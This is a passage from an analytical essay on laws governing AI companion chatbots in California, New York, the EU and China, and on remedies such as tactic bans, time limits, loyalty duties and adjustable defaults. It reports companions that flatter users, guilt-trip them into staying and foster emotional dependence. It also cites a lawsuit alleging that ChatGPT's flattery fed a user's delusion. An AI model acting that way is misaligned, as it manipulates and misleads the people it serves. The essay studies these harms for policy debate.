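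The new law may leave a gap in the first half of 2027, when neither SB 243's special duties towards known minors nor their replacements would apply. The law deletes the old duties, including the reminder to take a break, and doesn't delay the deletion to a later date. Californian laws normally take effect the following January, but the replacement duties start in July.

### Twelve restricted features in New York

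New York went further on October 28, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on companions and minors (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that providers may not offer to anyone under 18. The right-hand column below shows one way to sort these features by the main worry that banning each one addresses.

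| Restricted feature | Main worry |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human or alive, or feels human emotions | Uninformed choice, manipulation |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | Preference shaping |
| Presenting output as its own opinion or as an emotional appeal | Manipulation |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Manipulation, preference shaping |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Preference shaping |
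| Using personal or health information from over twelve hours ago, or from an earlier session | Preference shaping |
| Deceiving minors about its being a machine without feelings | Uninformed choice, manipulation |
| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general adds them | Preference shaping, manipulation |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse | Direct harm |
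| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or not seeking help | All of these |
| Optimising engagement in ways that override safety guardrails | Manipulation, preference shaping |
| Sexually explicit material | Direct harm |

The restriction on engagement is narrower than it looks, since a provider may still train for longer conversations if this doesn't override its safety guardrails. The other restrictions are very broad. New York's earlier law defines a companion partly by its memory of past conversations and its unprompted emotional questions, and the new law restricts both. In effect, the new law bans AI companionship for minors but still allows them useful chatbots that show little warmth.

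It also applies beyond companion apps, to almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, except narrow tools such as customer service bots. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays objections from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If a child confides in a chatbot, the reply "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could count as encouragement or as illegal flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a chocolate bar on Tuesday, the chatbot might not be allowed to use the allergy information.

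The allergy example is hard to answer. Using the information would protect the child without manipulating anyone, and California's memory rule has an exception for safety. New York's has none, although the new law leaves the state's crisis-protocol duty in place. The trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says companies might also have to restrict tutoring and homework tools. Its members have an obvious interest in saying so, but with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, a cautious company might well restrict them.

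Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. His veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, called the interactions the bill targeted abhorrent but rejected an approach that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". California's compromise in SB 1119 is a "reasonable measures" standard, which allows for honest mistakes but also lets companies argue about what was reasonable.

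### Emotional dependence in the KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on September 17, 2026. The act would limit the ability of children under 15 to open their own accounts on certain social networks and video platforms (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). Article 14 covers chatbots, and *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains how it would work.

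An EU proposal would require providers of companion and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, these chatbots couldn't reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. A chatbot built into a social network or game couldn't start automatically, and minors would have to be able to opt out easily. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal.

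This comes closer to the preference-shaping view than the American laws do, because its standard is how a design may affect a child over time. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child, and promises always to be there. Each message could seem kind, but after some months the child may turn to the companion before anyone else.

The provider would have to predict this before release. Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, which can make a chatbot agreeable and humanlike. A provider could test for dependence with a trial like the one in which Kirk and others randomly assigned adults to friendlier or colder chatbots. But that trial took four weeks, and a similar one on children would deliberately give some of them a design that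 the researchers suspect makes children dependent.

A narrower rule is easier to apply but may miss the problem. Britain, for example, plans to bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, objects that teenagers overwhelmingly use ChatGPT, and as a confidant rather than a lover.

### What age checks cost adults

A law that protects only minors also affects adults, because providers have to find out who is a minor. In New York, a provider may offer the restricted features only to users it has verified are adults. It may take a user's word about her age only if she says she is under 18. If Ruth lived in New York, she would have to prove her age before her companion could remember that her mother was ill.

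The law limits the intrusion. Providers must offer more than one method of checking, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the provider. They must also delete the information right after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. The check resembles showing a driving licence to buy wine, but a companion provider may also hold a year of the user's private conversations. Adults who use a companion for sexual role play or to talk about abuse have good reason to worry about a provider that keeps more information than it should.

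California mostly relies on a signal from the user's operating system or app store that tells the app the user's age bracket. This is probably less intrusive, because the companion's provider doesn't need to see documents. A provider can instead treat all its users as children. Unless the provider actually knew that Ruth was an adult, she would then lose her companion's memory and notifications and have to stop after an hour. She might like some of those settings if she could choose them.

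Defenders of choice can accept some inconvenience to adults to protect children, but they have a reason to prefer the Californian signal. Critics of manipulation think age checks are needed partly because the protections cover too few people. A provider that removed guilt trips for everyone wouldn't need to ask anyone's age first.

### Action against Replika

Regulators can also act under older, more general laws. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes two cases against Luka, the company behind Replika. In January 2025, three organisations sent a 67-page complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accusing Luka of deceptive marketing, faked testimonials and designs that exploited users' vulnerabilities to sell upgrades. Four months later, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million, citing inadequate age checks,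 an insufficient legal basis for processing emotional data, and a lack of openness about how the company used data.

The American complaint is only an accusation, and Mills reports no ruling on it. It comes closer to the manipulation view than the fine does, though faked testimonials are probably easier to prove than a design that exploits loneliness. The fine is a regulator's decision, but it is mainly about data. It supports informed choice and the protection of children, but does not establish that Replika manipulated anyone. Neither case is about whether Replika changed what its users wanted.

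SB 243 lets injured users sue without waiting for a regulator. New York's companion law relies on the attorney general for enforcement, and WSHU (2025) reports that the fines will help pay for suicide prevention. SB 1119 adds independent audits of how providers protect children, starting by 2029, but companies with revenue under $500 million don't need them until 2032. Character.AI, which sells only companionship, was taking in revenue at a rate of about $64 million a year in August 2026, so it could go unaudited for years after OpenAI has to comply.

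## Remedies that divide the views

Notices, easy exits and crisis protocols leave an informed adult free to have almost any companion she likes. The three views disagree more sharply about measures that limit what a provider may offer her even when she understands and wants it. For example, a strict ban on guilt and clinginess would remove the setting that makes Elena's companion jealous, even though she turned it on herself.

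### Bans on manipulative tactics

The best argument for banning tactics like the bedtime plea is that users can do little about them on their own. Ruth can't check how her companion responds to goodbyes before she subscribes. Customers may punish a provider for pleas, but apparently not for the curiosity hook, which keeps people longer. Most contented users would also lose very little under a ban, because they would keep their companions without the pleas.

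Opponents can answer that a legislator would have to define manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. A law that banned the six tactics from the study of goodbyes would forbid a companion to say "You're leaving already?" A cautious company might then remove melodramatic characters, such as brooding vampires, as well as guilt trips, and adults who enjoy melodrama would lose it for the protection of those who don't.

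Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, shares some of that worry. In *Manipulation as Theft* (2022) he argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated. He thinks followers of Kant should accept this right because manipulation fails to respect people as agents, and people who care mainly about welfare should accept it because manipulation replaces a person's decision about her own life with that of an outsider who knows less about it. The welfare argument is close to Mill's reason for leaving adults alone, so a defender of choice can't easily reject the right. Sunstein applies it to governments as well, so a law that made Ruth's companion shame her into seeing her friends would presumably violate it.

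Sunstein is more hesitant about a general legal right, because it could be vague and cover far too much. The law doesn't punish every lie, or unkindness as such. He would start by prohibiting particular practices, especially those that resemble theft because they take something from people who haven't really agreed to give it. A good candidate is the practice of having a companion quarrel with a user until she runs out of free messages and has to pay. The plea is a weaker candidate because it took forty minutes of Ruth's evening but no money.

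### The European ban

The EU's general ban, in Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, has applied since February 2025. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator has to establish every element in the left-hand column.

| What the ban requires | The plea that kept Ruth up for forty minutes |
|---|---|
| Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Yes, if the provider offers the companion in the EU |
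| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably, because it pretends to need her |
| The aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour | Arguably, since she had decided to go to bed |
| It does so by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful, since she knows what the plea is for |
| She takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken | Yes, she stays |
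| This causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to | Almost certainly not |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even where nobody intends to manipulate. That reading fits poorly with the word "purposefully", but it means that a plea selected by a reward model could still fall under the ban, even if nobody at the company wrote it.

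The same analysis describes the article as aimed at AI that manipulates people without their noticing, so it would seem not to cover a plea that Ruth sees through. But the act's preamble also mentions techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, and guilt can work that way.

Harm is the hardest element to prove. Neither one late night nor the extra half-minute that the plea gained in the experiment with Jessie is significant harm. A companion that threatens to kill itself if a frightened user leaves is a much stronger case for it. The preamble mentions harm that builds up over time, so a regulator might be able to count a year of lost sleep, but it would have to show that the pleas caused it. Most of the manipulative goodbyes that researchers recorded on companion apps would probably be legal.

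Defenders of choice have reason to like this threshold, because it allows Elena's jealous boyfriend unless he does real harm. Critics of manipulation think it tests for the wrong thing, because in their view the plea wrongs Ruth even on an evening when it does her no harm.

### From behaviour to preferences

The ban is also limited to effects on behaviour, and Ruth's companion may change what she wants long before she acts differently. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed that the draft act expressly prohibit AI systems that purposefully and materially distort people's preferences. The final article still mentions only behaviour.

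The argument is that preferences and behaviour affect each other. A system that learns what someone likes adjusts what it shows her, which alters what she does and in turn what she likes. An influence on her preferences may not affect her behaviour until much later. Suppose Ruth's companion makes her impatient with her friends in March, and in October she turns down a weekend away with them. A regulator who examined the October conversations would find nothing wrong.

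Franklin and his co-authors also suggest a way to recognise purpose in a machine without access to its internal states. A system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will cause it, and gains from it. Chai's method of sending whichever draft is most likely to get an answer seems to meet all four conditions. Meeting them shows that a system aims at an outcome, but not that the aim is bad.

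The proposal's main difficulty is defining "distort". Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. A companion that introduces Ruth to Schubert changes her preferences in this sense, and nobody wants to prohibit that. To identify distortion, the law would need an account of how her tastes ought to have developed, and every attempt to give one has had problems. It would be easier to require large providers to measure how their companions change people and to act on bad results, without declaring any particular change illegal.

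### What China's rules require

China has regulated emotional dependence directly, for adults as well as children. Five government agencies issued rules on human-like AI services on April 10, 2026, effective July 15. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, gives all 32 articles. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking and offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer service and study tools are exempt unless they offer such interaction.

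Several articles bear on what an adult may have:

- Article 8 forbids providers to pander to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also forbids using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their lawful interests.
- Article 10 forbids a provider to make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a goal of the service.
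- Article 13 requires a provider to step in if a user clearly shows that she is about to harm herself, or faces a major financial loss, and to tell her guardian or emergency contact.
- Article 18 requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and a prominent notice that the content comes from AI if the provider detects signs of over-reliance.
- Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, including by voice or keyword. The provider may not obstruct her by carrying on the conversation.

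Article 19 deals with the plea far more directly than the AI Act does. If "I'm off to bed" counts as asking to leave, a companion that begs Ruth to stay breaks the rule, and nobody has to prove that the plea harmed her or clouded her judgement. A defender of choice can welcome most of this, because the rule enforces a decision Ruth has already made. But the article has no exception for Elena, who might enjoy being begged to stay.

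Article 13 is harder for a defender of choice to accept. If Ruth told her companion that she was about to lose her savings, the provider might have to contact her sister, even if Ruth didn't want her to know. People who expect this may stop confiding in their companions, which would defeat much of the purpose of having one.

Article 8 comes closest to the preference-shaping view. 法治日报's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), a column in China's *Legal Daily*, argues that messages that are each lawful can add up to emotional manipulation, so regulators have to examine the service's design and goals. This fits Ruth's year with a companion that never says anything objectionable. Yet the ban on inducing dependence seems to apply only where real relationships suffer. If so, it would protect Ruth, whose friends still ring, more than a user who had no friends.

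The rules leave providers to work out what counts as dependence. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* supports the general approach and argues that American law should also protect adults from designed dependence. But it acknowledges that what is harmless comfort for one person may be dependency for another, and that the required safety assessments don't score dependence as a separate category. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the definitions and the use of a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and argue that the law should consider users' mental state. This would be fairer than treating everyone over sixty as fragile, but providers would have to assess their customers' mental state, which many adults would find more intrusive than a pop-up.

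Defenders of choice have a further reason for caution, because a government that can supervise intimate conversations to prevent dependence can also supervise them for other purposes. The same Article 8, for example, forbids companions to generate content that incites subversion of state power or goes against "core socialist values".

### The companions that disappeared

Around the July deadline, China's biggest AI platforms removed the characters users had built. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on June 30, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed on July 15. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, though far fewer will have had a companion there. Just Security reports that users had about ten days' notice. Some lost characters modelled on dead relatives.

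The rules did not obviously require this. They forbid virtual partners and relatives for minors but not for adults, and other companion apps stayed open. *When AI Companions Disappear* analysed 89 posts and about 3,400 comments and replies on the Chinese social platform RedNote, from April to August 2026. Users disagreed about whom to blame. Some thought regulators had left the companies little room. Others noticed that ByteDance's own companion app, Maoxiang, was still running, and suspected that the company wanted to move people to a product that earned more. The study could not establish the companies' motives.

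Many users called the restrictions one-size-fits-all because the rules seemed to treat adults like children and long relationships like casual ones. One contrasted the care people had received from their companions with "indiscriminate institutional disregard" (the researchers' wording, as they paraphrased every comment to protect privacy). Another argued that people may turn to AI because they have no other emotional support, so removing the AI can leave them with even less.

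These users mostly supported some rules. They proposed stronger protection for minors, time reminders, limits on particular functions, appeals, longer notice and complete copies of their chats. One would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges if established relationships could continue. People who post about losing a companion are likely to be more attached than most users, and some commenters may never have had one, so the study can't show how many people the closures hurt or whether others were better off. But it is good evidence that at least some attached users accept regulation and object to losing a particular companion without having a say.

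The closures weaken the case for broad duties with short deadlines, even if the companies went further than they had to. A company facing a vague rule will often find it cheapest to remove the whole feature. Regulators can suspend a service, and a giant platform would lose much more from that than from removing its companions. Fines can't have been the main threat, since those in the rules themselves stop at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000.

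### Bans on engagement optimisation

A ban on training companions for engagement has a large advantage over a ban on tactics because it doesn't require a list of forbidden sentences. If the provider no longer rewards its model for keeping Ruth talking, the plea, the curiosity hook and tactics nobody has thought of yet all lose their purpose. Ruth can still have a companion under such a ban. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), the law dean Chen Liang predicts that China's rules will push companies away from maximum immersion and stickiness towards healthier products with limits.

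The argument against such a ban is that people also spend time on things because those things are good. Faster replies alone would probably increase engagement. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers to keep people reading, and no one proposes banning that. A provider barred from training on engagement would also have to train on something else. If it uses ratings, its companion may learn to flatter users, or to give bad advice to those who reward it.

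A narrower ban looks more defensible. The law could forbid providers from rewarding a companion for anything it does to keep someone talking after she has said she is leaving, but let them make the conversation before that as enjoyable as they can. This would satisfy a critic of manipulation more than someone who worries about preference shaping, because Ruth's friends may still seem dull compared with a companion trained to fascinate her until she says she is leaving.

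### Time limits for adults

A compulsory limit of perhaps an hour a day would address that worry by protecting the rest of Ruth's evening, without anyone having to decide what is wrong with the companion. Laws sometimes limit informed adults in this way. Britain caps the stake on a single spin of an online slot machine at £5, however well a gambler understands the odds.

A cap on time is clearly hard paternalism, and hours are a poor measure of harm. Three hours may be the best part of a housebound man's day, while ten minutes with a companion that threatens suicide can do real damage. Gambling losses, by contrast, can be measured in money. Users could also easily evade a cap by switching to another app, unless the government kept a record of adults' use across all of them.

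China chose reminders, which are much milder, over a cap for adults. Ruth, who stops after two hours, would rarely see one. The notice for users who seem over-reliant might reach her, but somebody would have to watch her for symptoms. In Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), the legal scholar Liu Xiaochun suggests telling people who confuse virtual bonds with real ones, "This is a machine, not a real person". That message has the same weakness as the American notices.

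### Duties of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees may not exploit the trust placed in them. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), argue that companies should likewise have to act in the best interests of the people who entrust them with their data. Under such a duty, a companion provider could not use what Ruth has said about her back to sell her a mattress for a commission, or time George's voice upgrade for the hour when the bereaved buy most. The duty suits companions better than most products because their providers invite the same kind of trust that creates such duties elsewhere.

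Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a serious doubt about similar proposals in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company that makes money by holding people's attention also owes duties to its shareholders, and can't be loyal to both users and shareholders when their interests conflict. On this argument, changing the business model would be better than asking the company to behave well under it.

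Defenders of choice will ask whether the provider must be loyal to what Ruth wants or to what is good for her. If it must be loyal to what is good for her, her companion might refuse to talk after ten because she ought to be out more. The provider could avoid this by taking on a lawyer's duty to an adult client, which is to warn her that a plan is foolish and then usually do as she instructs. But that duty gives little protection to a client whose instructions the lawyer has spent a year shaping.

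If a client makes her solicitor a large gift that calls for an explanation, English courts presume that he unduly influenced her unless there is evidence that she decided freely, for instance after independent advice. A similar presumption could apply when a dependent user makes an unusually large purchase from the company that provides her AI companion. She could still buy what she liked, but the company would have to be ready to show that she had decided freely.

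### Duties to keep a companion stable

Lange would require notice of changes and a softened ending where a provider can't guarantee continuity. Users support making this law. People who lost their companions in China asked for longer notice, full chat histories and a period when they could still read old conversations. China's rules give them some of this by requiring providers to let users copy their chats and, where possible, to announce a closure in advance. But the rules set no minimum notice period, and ten days' notice is very short for someone who has talked to the same character for two years.

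A duty to keep the companion itself unchanged would be harder to justify. OpenAI needed to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o quickly, and users who loved the flattery shouldn't have been able to stop it. Old models also cost money to run, so a strict duty might drive small providers out of the market or discourage anyone from offering companions at all. A provider in Character.AI's position may have no money left to keep any promise.

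Some people on the protective side would not want a law requiring providers to keep companions running for ever. If a companion has gradually crowded out a user's friends, losing it might do her good, and such a law would prolong the problem. A defender of choice might also object that an adult should be free to take a cheaper companion with no guarantees. Both sides can accept a minimum notice period, with an exception for safety emergencies, and a rule that providers who promise permanence must set aside the money to keep that promise.

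### Design defects in court

Lawsuits can challenge a design without banning it beforehand. Under one common American test, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm and omitting that alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous. Someone injured by a companion that tries to keep users from leaving could point to apps that just say good night, and a jury could compare the two designs without a theory of manipulation.

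In the leading case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the alleged defects lay in its design rather than in the ideas its characters expressed, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts. Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October would normally pause any remaining suits against it.

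Adam Raine's parents make a similar design claim against OpenAI, which has denied in court that ChatGPT caused his death. Adults have sued too, including Allan Brooks, a Canadian in his forties who claims that ChatGPT's flattery led him into a delusion that he had made a mathematical breakthrough.

These suits appeal to defenders of choice more than a ban would, because a court acts only after an actual injury and can consider whether the user knew the risk. But a company that fears a ruinous verdict may withdraw a feature from a million contented adults to avoid harming a few. The suits also do almost nothing for Ruth, who has lost many evenings and perhaps some friends but has no injury that a court would recognise.

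### Outright prohibition

Almost every remedy except prohibition assumes that companions should exist in some form. The best argument for prohibition is that companions leave people who never chose one with fewer neighbours to meet. No notice or setting on Ruth's phone will fix that. A prohibitionist can also cite Mill, who thought that nobody may sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be free not to be free. If companions destroy people's ability to choose a different life, a liberal has some reason to forbid them.

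The comparison with slavery fails for most users, since many people leave. No one has yet shown that the effect on the neighbours is large enough to justify taking a companion away from someone who says it keeps him from hurting himself.

Prohibition would also be hard to enforce fairly. After the closures in China, some users rebuilt their companions on other platforms or on their own machines. When a RedNote user recommended running one locally, another replied that they didn't have a computer. A ban would fall hardest on people like that, while anyone with money and technical skill could keep using a companion. A ban on companion apps would also leave out general assistants such as ChatGPT, and extending it to them would require preventing them from responding kindly to users.

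### Defaults that adults can change

Many of these conflicts would be less severe if adults could decide which protections to keep. A provider could let Ruth choose how her companion says goodbye, whether it sends notifications and how readily it disagrees with her. Such controls accommodate the differences between her and Elena. But few people look through settings, so most users would keep the provider's defaults.

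The law could instead set the defaults. Companions for adults would say goodbye without pressuring the user to stay, send no messages between sessions, report the hours used each month, and show no advertising based on what users confide. An adult could switch off any of these protections. Defenders of choice have little reason to object, since some default is unavoidable and the present one suits the provider. Critics of manipulation would get a companion that begs users to stay only if they turn that behavior on. If Elena turns the jealousy on, she consents to it far more clearly than by clicking "accept" on the terms of service.

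Providers would have good reason to talk people out of the defaults. Since 2010, American banks have needed a customer's agreement before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and everyday card payments. *When Nudges Fail* (2013), by the law professor Lauren Willis, describes how banks pressed customers to agree. Those who overdrew most often were especially likely to do so. A companion could press much harder than a bank, by telling Ruth every evening that it wished it were allowed to miss her.

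The companion should therefore have no part in the decision. Ruth could change her settings only on a plain screen outside the conversation, and a change that removes a protection could take effect the next day, when the mood has passed. The provider could ask her again after a year. People who worry about preference shaping would still object that by then the companion will have shaped her answer. Asking her on the first day would avoid that, though she may reasonably change her mind.

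Some protections shouldn't be optional, because nobody can knowingly choose to go without them. Ruth can agree to hear adverts, but she can't knowingly agree to adverts she won't recognise. Settings also don't change how a companion was trained. If it was trained to hold a user's attention, she can switch off the pleas, but it may hold her attention in another way. Defaults that users can change would probably satisfy most defenders of choice and many critics of manipulation, but the preference-shaping view would still require someone to monitor what happens to users over time.

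### Engineered choices and real ones

Suppose Ruth switches off every protection in her second year. A defender of choice who checks only that she is an adult, knew what she was doing and clicked to confirm will accept her decision. But if the companion spent the previous months acting hurt about having to say plain goodbyes, the product brought that decision about, and respecting it mainly serves the provider. To avoid this, the defender has to examine how she came to decide, which requires asking the provider for records it would rather keep private.

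The opposite mistake is to treat the attachment itself as evidence of manipulation. Martin knows what his companion is, nobody has pressured him, and after two years he still prefers it to dating. A critic can say that the product has shaped him and that his contentment is therefore to be expected. But if the critic would also say the product had shaped Martin if he were miserable, nothing Martin reported could change the critic's verdict. Before overriding Martin's choice, the critic needs evidence besides the preference itself, such as a tactic the provider used, a friend Martin misses, or a failed attempt to leave.
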